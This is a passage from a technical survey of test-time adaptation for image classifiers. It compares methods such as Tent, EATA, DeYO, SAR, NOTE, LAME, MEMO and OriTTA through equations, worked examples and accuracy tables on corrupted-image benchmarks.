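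They explain this with a linear classifier for two classes, +1 and −1. Let $v(x)$ be an image's features and $\hat y$ its predicted class. An entropy step adds a positive multiple of $\hat y\,v(x)$ to the classifier's weights. The step brings the average scores of the two classes closer together, which makes them harder to separate, if

$$\hat y\,v(x)^\top(\bar v_+-\bar v_-)<0,$$

where $\bar v_+$ and $\bar v_-$ are the average features of the test images that truly belong to each class.

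Suppose the two features measure a waterbird's shape and a water background. In a test set where the backgrounds have switched, waterbirds average (0.8, 0.3) and landbirds (0.2, 0.7), so the difference is (0.6, −0.4). If the classifier weights both features equally, images with features (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) get the same score and the same entropy. The dot product with the difference is $0.54-0.04=0.50$ for the first image, so adapting on it helps, and $0.06-0.36=-0.30$ for the second, so adapting on it does harm.

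Checking this condition requires labels, so Lee and colleagues' method, DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), instead cuts the image into a 4×4 grid, shuffles the pieces and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls. A fall from 0.90 to 0.30 suggests that the prediction relied on the object's shape, while a fall to only 0.85 suggests that it relied on background or texture, which survive the shuffling. DeYO uses only images that have low entropy and a fall above a threshold (0.2 to 0.3 worked best), and gives more weight to those with lower entropy and larger falls. The shuffled image requires one extra forward pass.

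Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, later ran the same methods on Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy over all images and in the worst group:

| Method | Lee: all | Lee: worst group | Chen: all | Chen: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 83.2% | 64.9% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% | 91.7% | 63.5% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
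| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 75.7% |

Both teams found that Tent and EATA lower accuracy on the worst-performing group and that DeYO raises it, although DeYO's gain over the unadapted network was about half as large in the second team's test (4.8 points against 9.0). The shuffling test assumes that shape identifies the class, so it would probably work poorly for tissue samples or building materials, where texture often identifies the class instead.

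### How well the filters' gains hold up

EATA's advantage over Tent on ImageNet-C is well supported. At severity 5, Niu and colleagues, who introduced EATA, reported average accuracies of 42.6% for Tent and 47.8% for EATA. Lee and colleagues, who compared both with their own method, got 43.1% and 47.8%. Chen and colleagues got 51.9% and 63.9% with a vision transformer.

The evidence that DeYO improves on EATA there is weaker. Lee and colleagues report a gain of 0.8 points, but DeYO was 0.4 points behind in Chen and colleagues' test. It would have been ahead in that test without zoom blur, on which it scored 46.5% and EATA scored 60.5%.

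EATA's benefit also disappeared when Chen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy was 74.0%, the same as test-time normalisation alone, while Tent reached 75.2%. The redundancy threshold may be the cause. With ten equally common classes, a prediction's similarity to the average prediction cannot fall below 0.32, so the ImageNet threshold of 0.05 would exclude almost every image. Niu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and found a slightly lower error than Tent's, 19.7% compared with 20.2%.

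These filters favour images that the network classifies correctly, but many of the predictions they keep are still wrong. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, 4,966 of 50,000 images passed both of DeYO's tests before adaptation, and the network classified 49.1% of them correctly, compared with 9.9% of the 42,095 that failed both. This reduces the apparent conflict with the experiment in *The Entropy Enigma*, in which adapting only on initially misclassified images kept most of the gain.

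The misclassified images in *The Entropy Enigma* had an average entropy well above EATA's threshold, but they were still useful. High-entropy images may provide a noisy signal that adds up over many steps. If so, dropping them would speed up adaptation, but this would not show that the network learns nothing from them.

In Lee and colleagues' ablation on ImageNet-C, weighting images by entropy helped more than excluding those with high entropy. An entropy threshold alone raised Tent's accuracy from 43.1% to 44.3%, entropy weights alone raised it to 45.9%, and the two together raised it to 47.4%. Some of the gain may come from larger update steps, because every image below EATA's threshold has a weight above 1.

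### Rewarding predictions that cover all classes

Filtering by entropy does little against a network that is confidently assigning everything to one class. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, asked what a network's predictions would look like if the shift were gone. Each should be confident, and together they should cover the classes. Their method, SHOT, freezes the final classifier and trains the layers before it with a loss called information maximisation:

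$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)-H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

Minimising the first term makes each prediction more confident, as in Tent. Minimising the second raises the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when every class has the same average probability.

This example has two classes, A and B, and two batches of two inputs. In one batch, the network assigns one input to each class. In the other, it assigns both inputs to A. A push is the change that a gradient step of size 1 would make to the difference between an input's scores for A and B, if the step could adjust that difference directly.

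| | Split batch | One-class batch |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Average entropy | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.688 | 0.423 |
| Information-maximisation loss | −0.275 | −0.010 |
| Pushes from entropy alone | 0.099 and −0.111 | 0.099 and 0.111 |
| Pushes from both terms | 0.090 and −0.127 | 0.021 and −0.028 |

Entropy alone gives both batches the same loss, but the second term makes the loss much lower for the split batch. In the one-class batch, it also pushes the prediction for the less confident input towards B instead of A. This is the right correction if that input belongs to B and the network has begun to favour A, but a step towards a mistake if both inputs belong to A.

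A larger set of images doesn't solve this problem when the true classes are unbalanced. Suppose 90% of the inputs belong to class A. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 1 for every input has a loss of −0.325. A network that also predicts with probability 1 but assigns half the inputs to each class has a lower loss, −0.693, although at least 40% of its predictions are wrong.

Nielen and colleagues avoid this error by giving every predicted class equal weight in the entropy loss, since completely certain predictions have zero loss whatever their proportions. Equal weights make a collapse less likely to start, but they don't reverse one, because the predictions after a complete collapse are also certain and the loss is again zero.

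The balance between classes matters even more in segmentation, where a small object may cover only a few per cent of the pixels. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes how entropy updates over thousands of pixels can amplify the dominant class until the predicted mask is useless. The method uses class-balanced anchors to correct the boundary between object and background. It does not force the two to have equal areas, which would be just as wrong.

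Even with balanced classes, information maximisation can assign a group of images to the wrong class. SHOT therefore adds pseudo-labels derived from the target features. It computes an average feature vector for each class, weighting each image by its predicted probability for that class, and assigns each image to the nearest average. It then recomputes the averages and labels once and trains on the new labels. With both the diversity term and pseudo-labels, SHOT reached 71.8% average accuracy on Office-Home, an object-recognition benchmark, compared with 67.6% for the best earlier method. Its main drawback is that it works offline.

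### Restoring the original weights

Balanced predictions don't stop the embeddings from drifting away from a frozen classifier over a long test stream. CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, tries to limit drift in two ways. One copy of the network, the student, learns from the predictions of another, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The method also averages predictions over altered versions of an image, which makes them more accurate on the whole. After each update, it restores a random selection of the student's weights:

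$$\theta\leftarrow M\odot\theta^0+(1-M)\odot\theta.$$

Each entry of $M$ is 1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. CoTTA restores 0.1% of the weights at each step, so each weight returns to its original value once every 1,000 steps on average. *CTTA-T* (2025), a method for text, restores the teacher instead, to avoid disrupting the parameters that matter for prediction. CoTTA's extra predictions take time, and *CRoP* (2024) warns that the delay can rule it out for time-sensitive uses.

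*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses a much simpler method. It minimises EATA's filtered and weighted entropy without the penalty, and resets the whole network to its original state every 1,000 steps, which is every 64,000 images with batches of 64.

Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because the model adapts quickly with this loss. On corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The interval between resets matters little as long as it isn't too short. Average accuracy on those corruptions was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

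### Adapting to 7.5 million images

Earlier continual tests joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues considered this too short to show whether a method stays stable. The difficulty also jumps from one corruption to the next, which makes a gradual decline hard to see.

Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), has 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two corruptions, and one fades out as the other grows stronger, in steps of a quarter of a severity level. To keep the difficulty constant, they measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on every combination of corruptions and severities, then chose a path through the combinations that keeps this accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%. Each of the three difficulties is run with three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions, making 27 runs in total.

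These are ResNet-50's average accuracies:

| Method | 15 corruptions in sequence | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Test-time normalisation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| SLR | 12.4% | 22.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without the penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
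| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Test-time normalisation, which takes no gradient steps and so has no updates to accumulate, did better on CCC than every method except EATA and RDumb. Results on the shorter stream are misleading for CoTTA and for EATA without its penalty, which both beat normalisation there but did worse than no adaptation on medium CCC. The penalty lowers EATA's accuracy by two points on the shorter stream but raises it from 1.1% to 35.4% on the longer one.

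SLR rewards an even spread of predictions over the classes, as SHOT does, and also freezes the last layer. It still failed, with large differences between runs (a standard deviation of 18 points on easy CCC). A balancing term is therefore not enough to keep a method stable. Class balancing may still help, since SLR's failure could be due to its loss, whose gradient doesn't vanish for confident predictions.

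CoTTA and RDumb both restore each weight about once every 1,000 steps. CoTTA restores a few weights at a time, so each restored weight joins a network that has otherwise drifted and continues to learn from a drifted teacher. RDumb restores all the weights together, so no drift carries over. This may explain the difference in their results, although the two methods also use different losses.

RDumb's lead over EATA is modest on a ResNet-50 but larger on some transformers. On medium CCC with a standard vision transformer, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, below the unadapted network's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%. A stronger penalty didn't stabilise EATA. RDumb can also lower accuracy: on hard CCC with a Swin transformer, it reached 8.0%, compared with 9.3% without adaptation.

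Resetting on a fixed schedule also discards useful adaptation when conditions haven't changed. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* notes that accuracy falls sharply after each reset and that the best interval probably differs between streams. Resetting only when needed would be better, but that requires a warning sign of collapse. Weight growth appears too late to serve as one, because Press and colleagues found that the weights grew very large only after accuracy had collapsed.

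### Limiting confidence

Another group of methods changes the entropy loss so that it stops rewarding ever greater confidence. A softmax output of 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, can represent the amount of evidence. Parameters of 9 and 1 give the same average prediction as parameters of 90 and 10, namely 0.9 and 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0.09 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

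*COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) uses a Dirichlet distribution to model the network's uncertainty during adaptation, so that updates favour lower confidence on unreliable images. Its loss can replace ordinary entropy in existing methods and puts a data-dependent lower bound on entropy. However, a limit on confidence doesn't by itself prevent collapse. Keeping the average entropy at 0.5 or more would stop Kang and Guo's bound on the dominant class's average probability from rising above 0.61, but the network could still predict the same class for every image.

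Other methods lower entropy only in some cases. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) extends EATA with a term that raises or lowers entropy depending on the image, and with a loss that encourages consistent predictions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* lists REM, a 2025 method that uses a masked form of entropy minimisation to avoid collapse.

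### Realigning features with the classifier

Chen and colleagues start from *neural collapse*, which despite its name is not a failure. Late in ordinary training, the embeddings of each class gather around a single point, and that point lines up with the classifier's weight vector for the class. Chen and colleagues extend this from class averages to single images. For an embedding $h_i$ and the weight vector $w_j$ of class $j$, they measure

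$$d_{ij}=\left\lVert\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}-\frac{w_j}{\lVert w_j\rVert}\right\rVert,$$

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. During training, the distance to the true class shrinks towards zero. On corrupted images that the network gets wrong, the embedding is far from the true class's vector and closer to that of the predicted class, and the gap between these two distances widens as the corruption gets heavier.

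The misalignment they call the cause of the lost accuracy is nearly a restatement of it. If all the weight vectors have the same length and there is no bias term, the predicted class is the one whose weight vector is closest to the image's embedding, so every misclassified image must be closer to a wrong vector than to the right one. The measurements show how far the embeddings move, but not why.

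NCTTA can still be useful. It ranks the classes by a mixture of their predicted probability and how close their vectors are to the embedding, then pulls the embedding towards the vectors of the top few classes and away from the rest. Using several classes reduces the damage when the first prediction is wrong. NCTTA also minimises entropy, with an entropy threshold and weights similar to those of EATA and DeYO.

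On ImageNet-C at severity 5, NCTTA raised a vision transformer's accuracy to 66.5%, compared with 51.9% for Tent. Nearly half of that difference comes from the snow and frost corruptions, on which Tent did worse than the unadapted network. EATA is the fairer comparison, and its accuracy was 63.9%, 2.6 points below NCTTA's.

In the ablation, adding the alignment loss raised accuracy by 3.7 points for plain Tent and by 13.3 points, from 53.2% to 66.5%, for a version that already had the threshold and weights. The larger gain probably overstates the value of alignment, because that version started more than 10 points below EATA, which has the same kind of threshold and weights.

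Chen and colleagues also tested a stream in which the corruption kept changing. NCTTA averaged 71.3% over the five severities, compared with 69.8% for DeYO and 69.6% for EATA. All these NCTTA figures come from Chen and colleagues themselves, and they did not test the method on CCC, where several methods that looked stable on shorter streams eventually failed.

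## Few classes, mixed shifts, single images and hostile inputs in the test stream

Test-time normalisation and entropy minimisation both treat each batch as a representative sample of one target distribution. When it is, the batch mean and variance describe the shift rather than the particular objects in the batch, and the entropy gradient comes from a representative mix of classes. Shuffled benchmarks meet this condition, but images from a car's camera often don't. Consecutive frames show the same objects, the weather can change within a batch, and images may have to be classified one at a time. A system that accepts images from the public may also receive some from an attacker.

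### Images that arrive in class order

The mix of classes a car's camera sees changes along its route, from mostly other cars on a motorway to cars, pedestrians and cyclists in a city centre. In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) reordered CIFAR-10-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together, and ran existing methods on a ResNet-18 in batches of 64. Without adaptation, the error was 42.3%. Test-time normalisation lowered it to 21.6% on the shuffled stream but raised it to 73.4% on the ordered one. This is the label-shift failure again, but here the class frequencies are skewed within each batch and unchanged over the whole stream.

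Tent's error on the ordered stream was 76.4%, only 3 points above that of normalisation alone, so the batch statistics cause most of the damage there. Entropy minimisation can add damage that builds up over time. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) explains that a run of batches from one class pushes the decision boundary away from that class, until images of a class that hasn't appeared yet fall on the wrong side. In the paper's test on class-ordered batches, entropy minimisation made the network collapse at two of three learning rates, and the entropy curves did not distinguish these runs from the successful one.

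Gong and colleagues found that larger batches repair much of the damage, because they contain more classes, but the system then has to wait longer before it can predict. Their own method, NOTE, removes the batch from the normalisation step. Its normalisation layer computes each channel's mean $\tilde\mu$ over the $L$ positions of a single image and compares it with the stored mean $\bar\mu$. If the positions were independent draws from the stored distribution, $\tilde\mu$ would vary around $\bar\mu$ with a standard error of $\bar\sigma/\sqrt L$. The layer ignores a difference of up to $\alpha$ standard errors and corrects for the rest:

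$$\mu=\bar\mu+\psi\!\left(\tilde\mu-\bar\mu;\ \alpha\frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt L}\right),\qquad \psi(x;\lambda)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max(|x|-\lambda,\,0).$$

It treats the variance in the same way, and $\alpha$ is 4 in all the experiments. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0, a stored standard deviation of 2 and 64 positions. The standard error is 0.25, so the threshold is 1. An image with a channel mean of 0.8 is normalised with the stored mean of 0, and one with a channel mean of 3 is normalised with a mean of 2. (Neighbouring positions are correlated, so ordinary images vary more than the formula assumes. A large $\alpha$ leaves some room for this.)

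NOTE also adapts, but on images from a small memory instead of the latest batch:

1. The network predicts each image as it arrives, in a single forward pass.
2. The first 64 images go into the memory with their predicted classes.
3. After that, an image whose predicted class is not among the most common in the memory replaces a random image from one of the most common classes.
4. An image whose predicted class is already among the most common can only replace another image of its own class. The probability of this is the number of images of that class in the memory divided by the number seen so far.
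5. After every 64 images, NOTE moves the stored statistics slightly towards those of the memory and takes one entropy step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$, using the images in the memory.

If the memory holds seven cars, no other class has more, and the network has already predicted "car" 700 times, the next car has a 1% chance of entering the memory. A long run of cars therefore has little effect on what the memory holds.

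Boudiaf and colleagues leave the whole network unchanged and correct only its predictions. Their method, LAME, looks for class probabilities $z_i$ that stay close to the network's own probabilities $q_i$ but agree among similar images in the batch. It minimises

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(z_i\,\Vert\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i^\top z_j,$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far $z_i$ has moved from $q_i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$. Starting from $z_i=q_i$, LAME repeats the update

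$$z_{ik}\leftarrow\frac{q_{ik}\exp\big(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\big)}{\sum_{c}q_{ic}\exp\big(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jc}\big)}$$

until the values settle. (The objective as printed would put a factor of 2 in front of the sums over $j$, which only amounts to rescaling the similarities.)

Suppose the network gives three images probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for class A, and the rest for class B, and each pair of images has a similarity of 1. For the third image, the other two contribute $0.9+0.8=1.7$ to A and $0.1+0.2=0.3$ to B. Its odds of A rise from $0.4/0.6=0.67$ to $0.67\times e^{1.4}=2.7$, which is a probability of 0.73, so the predicted class changes from B to A. This corrects a mistake if the three images are frames of the same video, but may introduce one if the third image shows a different object with similar features.

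LAME resets after each batch, so errors can't accumulate. Unlike SHOT, it doesn't reward balanced predictions, which suits batches from a single class.

The table gives Gong and colleagues' error rates at severity 5. For ImageNet-C, they sorted the images completely by class.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, ordered | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, ordered | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, ordered | ImageNet-C, shuffled |
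|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Test-time normalisation | 73.4% | 21.6% | 65.0% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 76.0% |
| Tent | 76.4% | 18.8% | 66.9% | 40.3% | 96.9% | 76.0% |
| LAME | 36.2% | 44.1% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| NOTE | 21.1% | 20.1% | 47.0% | 46.4% | 80.6% | 70.3% |

LAME lowers the error by 3 to 6 points on ordered streams and raises it slightly on shuffled ones. In a shuffled batch of 64 ImageNet images, an image shares its class with only 0.06 others on average, so its neighbours provide almost no useful information.

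NOTE has the lowest error on all three ordered streams, but the comparison is uneven because its normalisation layer has to replace BN during training, whereas the other methods start from an ordinary network. On ordered CIFAR-10-C, the new layer alone, with no adaptation, lowers the error from 42.3% to 24.6%, which accounts for 17.7 points of NOTE's 21.2-point reduction. The memory matters more on CIFAR-100-C, where it lowers the error from 54.5% to 47.0%. Most of that benefit comes from spreading the stored images over time. When Gong and colleagues sampled evenly over time without balancing the predicted classes, the average error on the two ordered CIFAR streams was 34.3%, compared with 34.0% for the full method. On ImageNet-C, class order still raises NOTE's error by 10 points, perhaps because 64 stored images can't represent 1,000 classes.

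The same pattern appears in streams that nobody reordered. Gong and colleagues tested frames from a driving dataset with artificial rain, movement data from body-worn sensors, and smartphone sensor data:

| Method | Driving in rain | Body-worn sensors | Smartphone sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 12.3% | 62.6% | 50.2% |
| Test-time normalisation | 35.4% | 68.6% | 56.0% |
| Tent | 39.6% | 64.1% | 56.0% |
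| LAME | 11.3% | 61.0% | 50.7% |
| NOTE | 10.9% | 51.0% | 45.4% |

Tent more than triples the error on driving scenes, the application that papers on test-time adaptation mention most often. NOTE's advantage over the unadapted network there is small compared with its standard deviation of 3.6 points over three runs, so the only firm conclusion from that column is that using batch statistics increases error.

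Boudiaf and colleagues compared methods across seven test streams, three of them ordered, with settings they had chosen on other streams. Average accuracy with the ResNet-50 used to choose the settings was 52.1% without adaptation, 49.7% with Tent and 55.7% with LAME. With another publicly available copy of ResNet-50 and the same settings, it was 53.4%, 28.5% and 57.7%, respectively. LAME's gains averaged 6.7 points on the ordered streams and reached 15 points on ImageNet-V2 in class order. On shuffled streams with balanced classes, LAME was up to about half a point worse than no adaptation. It used about half the time and memory of methods that update the network.

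Correcting the predictions can be combined with updating the network. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes ROID, which continually averages the adapted weights with the source weights and adjusts for the class frequencies in the current batch. ROID estimates these frequencies from the average prediction $\hat p$ and smooths them to

$$\bar p=\frac{\hat p+\gamma}{1+\gamma C},$$

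where $C$ is the number of classes and $\gamma$ here is the amount of smoothing, not an affine parameter. With ten classes and $\gamma=0.1$, an estimated share of 50% becomes 30%. The smoothing is stronger when the batch looks balanced, so that a small chance imbalance doesn't favour any class.

### Normalisation that ignores the rest of the batch

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, attribute the problems with class order, mixed corruptions and small batches to batch statistics. These statistics are biased towards the classes present, average over corruptions that need different corrections, or rest on too few images. They therefore recommend networks that normalise each image separately, using either GroupNorm or the layer normalisation found in transformers, which pools all of an image's features. With either method, one image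 does not affect how the network normalises another, although all the images still share $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

With Gaussian noise at severity 3, Tent's accuracy fell sharply on a BN network once batches had fewer than eight images, but stayed stable on GroupNorm and layer-norm networks. At severity 5, the GroupNorm network did worse with Tent than with no adaptation, even on a shuffled stream where Tent improved the BN network. This is likely because BN with batch statistics removes part of the shift before entropy minimisation starts, while GroupNorm doesn't.

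Niu and colleagues recorded the norm of the entropy gradient during adaptation to find out how the GroupNorm network collapsed. The norm jumped as the predictions began to concentrate on one class, then dropped almost to zero. They infer that images with unusually large gradients push the network into collapse. The collapse could also have caused the jump, so their results with SAR, a method that limits the influence of those images, are better evidence.

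Capping the gradient directly did not work well, because the right cap depends on the network and the corruption, and a cap low enough to prevent collapse left almost no improvement. Entropy is easier to use because its range depends only on the number of classes, $C$. SAR leaves out every image whose entropy exceeds $0.4\log C$, the threshold from EATA. This removes uncertain images and some of those with large gradients.

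Some confident images have large gradients too, and the threshold lets them through. SAR therefore looks for parameters at which a badly directed step does little damage. Instead of the entropy at the current parameters $\theta$, it minimises the highest entropy within a small distance $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} H(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Suppose there is one parameter and two possible minima. Entropy grows as $100\theta^2$ near the first and as $\theta^2$ near the second. With $\rho=0.05$, the worst nearby entropy is 0.25 higher than at the first minimum but only 0.0025 higher than at the second, so the objective favours the second, flatter minimum.

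Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAR approximates it by computing the entropy gradient $g$ and moving temporarily to $\theta+\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$, where the entropy should be higher. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original $\theta$. As a last resort, SAR restores the saved parameters when a running average of the entropy becomes very small, since a collapsed network makes every prediction with near-total confidence.

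Niu and colleagues tested each difficulty separately on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The class-ordered streams contain one corruption at a time in batches of 64, and the mixed stream contains all 15 corruptions. These are the average accuracies:

| Network | Method | Class order | Mixed corruptions | Batches of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN | Unadapted | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| | Tent | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
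| | EATA | 0.9% | 26.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, GroupNorm | Unadapted | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| | Tent | 22.0% | 13.4% | 21.5% |
| | EATA | 31.6% | 38.1% | 36.5% |
| | SAR | 37.2% | 38.3% | 34.5% |
| Vision transformer, layer norm | Unadapted | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| | Tent | 47.3% | 16.5% | 47.7% |
| | EATA | 49.9% | 55.7% | 46.6% |
| | SAR | 58.0% | 57.1% | 56.3% |

Changing the normalisation layer prevents the near-total failures but doesn't make Tent reliable. The mixed stream has 750,000 images, far more than the others, so Tent's collapse on the transformer may be due as much to long adaptation as to mixing. On a mixture at severity 3, Tent reached 70.2% accuracy on the same transformer, close to SAR's 70.7%. On the GroupNorm network, Tent lowered accuracy even on this mixture, from 54.0% without adaptation to 33.1%, while SAR raised it to 57.4%.

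SAR had the highest average accuracy in five of the six comparisons on networks without BN. EATA was ahead in the sixth, though it needs source images. SAR still did worse than the unadapted network on some corruptions. On the class-ordered stream with GroupNorm, its accuracy was 23.9% on snow, compared with 40.4% for the unadapted network, and 7.1% on elastic distortion, compared with 18.7%.

The ablation on class-ordered streams supports both main parts of SAR. On the GroupNorm network, entropy minimisation alone averaged 24.6%, adding the threshold raised this to 31.7%, and adding the search for flat regions raised it to 37.0%. Resetting added nothing on that network, but on the transformer it raised the average from 54.5% to 58.2%. That gain came entirely from snow and frost, where adaptation failed without resetting. *Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR with a bank of class prototypes and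 with penalties meant to stop the features from collapsing.

### Adapting to one image and resetting

The order and mixture of the stream can't affect a method that adapts to each image separately and then resets. However, a single image provides little information, and minimising the entropy of one prediction mostly raises the probability of the class that is already most probable. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, add information by altering the image in ways that shouldn't change its label.

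MEMO makes $B$ altered copies of the image, averages the predictions for them and computes the entropy of that average:

$$\bar p=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}p(\tilde x_b),\qquad L=H(\bar p).$$

MEMO takes one gradient step on all the network's parameters, predicts the class of the original image, then restores the parameters. It alters the image with AugMix, which avoids operations resembling the benchmark corruptions, so the method uses no advance information about the test corruptions. On BN networks, MEMO also mixes the single image's statistics with the stored statistics, which get a weight of 16/17.

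Tent minimises the average entropy of separate predictions, whereas MEMO averages the predictions for altered copies of one image and minimises the entropy of the result. Suppose a two-class network gives class A a probability of 0.99 for one copy and 0.01 for another. The average entropy is only 0.06, so Tent's loss would be close to its minimum even though the predictions contradict each other. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69, so reducing MEMO's loss makes the predictions more consistent. They can still converge on the wrong class if the network already predicts it for most of the copies.

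Zhang and colleagues report that MEMO gains 1 to 8 points over ordinary prediction, including 1 to 4 points on ImageNet-A, where new normalisation statistics had hardly helped. MEMO also did better on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R than averaging the predictions over the altered copies, so the gradient step accounts for part of the gain.

In Niu and colleagues' tests, MEMO's accuracy was almost the same in all three difficult settings, at about 24% on the BN network, 31% with GroupNorm and 39% on the transformer. It never fell below the unadapted average, but on the transformer it was 17 to 19 points behind SAR, which learns from earlier images. MEMO was also much slower, taking 55,980 seconds (1.1 seconds per image) to process 50,000 images on one graphics processor, compared with 110 seconds for Tent and 115 for SAR.

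### Learning from a stream one image at a time

In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) try to keep the benefit of earlier images without using batches. They test on all 15 corruptions at severity 5, with one update per image and ten runs per setting. In the protocol they call episodic, the network resets only when the corruption changes, so on ImageNet-C it adapts to 50,000 images before each reset. In the continual protocol, it goes through all 15 corruptions without an external reset, although a method may reset itself. Each protocol has a shuffled version and one in which the images of each class arrive in a single block.

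Their method, OriTTA, derives a target for each class from the frozen final classifier before any test image arrives. Let $w_c$ be the classifier's weight vector for class $c$ and $\bar w$ the average over the classes. The direction

$$v_c=\frac{w_c-\bar w}{\lVert w_c-\bar w\rVert}$$

is the one in which the score of class $c$ rises fastest relative to the average score. To find out where features normally lie without any source data, OriTTA creates one synthetic image per class, by adjusting random pixels until the network assigns the image to that class with high confidence. It then chooses an origin $\omega$ at which all the class scores are close together and which is near the average feature of the synthetic images. The target for class $c$ is

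$$\mu_c=\omega+s\,v_c,$$

where $s$ is the median distance of the synthetic images' features from $\omega$, ignoring directions that don't affect the predictions.

At test time, OriTTA uses an image directly in the update only if its feature lies in a cone around the direction of its predicted class and is among the fifth of such features seen so far that are closest to the target. The selection does not use confidence. The update turns the feature towards the class direction and pulls it inwards if it is too far out. OriTTA also stores one image per predicted class and regularly pulls the stored images' features back to their targets, so that the model doesn't forget a class while it is absent from the stream.

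OriTTA also uses the stored images to detect collapse. A network that has not collapsed should assign them to different classes, whatever the stream contains. If the network assigns more than a quarter of them to one class, OriTTA restores the source weights.

These are the average accuracies on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 with GroupNorm. ReCAP is another recent method based on entropy minimisation.

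| Method | Reset per corruption, shuffled | Reset per corruption, class blocks | No external reset, shuffled | No external reset, class blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 43.2% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 46.3% | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 49.0% | 40.8% | 42.0% |

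The same kind of network scored 30.6% without adaptation in Niu and colleagues' tests. Every method except OriTTA scores below that in the two right-hand columns, so a user who ran any of the others continuously on single images would have had better results without adaptation.

Average accuracy also hides how much repeated runs can differ. Hwang and colleagues tested each method on the fog corruption 100 times, using shuffled streams and different random seeds, and counted a run as collapsed if accuracy fell below 5%. Tent collapsed in all 100 runs, DeYO in 66 and ReCAP in 33, while EATA, SAR and OriTTA never collapsed. If a method collapses a third of the time, there is about a 30% chance that three runs will include no collapse.

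OriTTA's collapse test may be its most useful part, because other methods can use it. SAR's own test monitors entropy, and in the continual protocol with class blocks it triggered about 9,000 resets per run. Each reset restored the parameters saved at the start of the current corruption, which had already deteriorated. With OriTTA's test and a reset to the source weights, SAR reset three times per run and its accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.5%. RDumb, which resets on a fixed schedule, reset eleven times and reached 28.6%. The change to SAR altered both the trigger and the restored parameters, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

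OriTTA's advantage is much smaller on a vision transformer, at 0.4 to 1.3 points over the best alternative. On CIFAR-10-C the advantage is large, with OriTTA reaching 73.4% on shuffled images with a reset per corruption, compared with 56.7% for the best alternative. However, Guha Majumdar and Saha got 79.6% with the same architecture just by replacing the statistics in batches of 200, so large, well-mixed batches are still useful. All of OriTTA's results come from its developers, who used synthetic corruptions and say that natural shifts remain to be tested.

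### Malicious images in the batch

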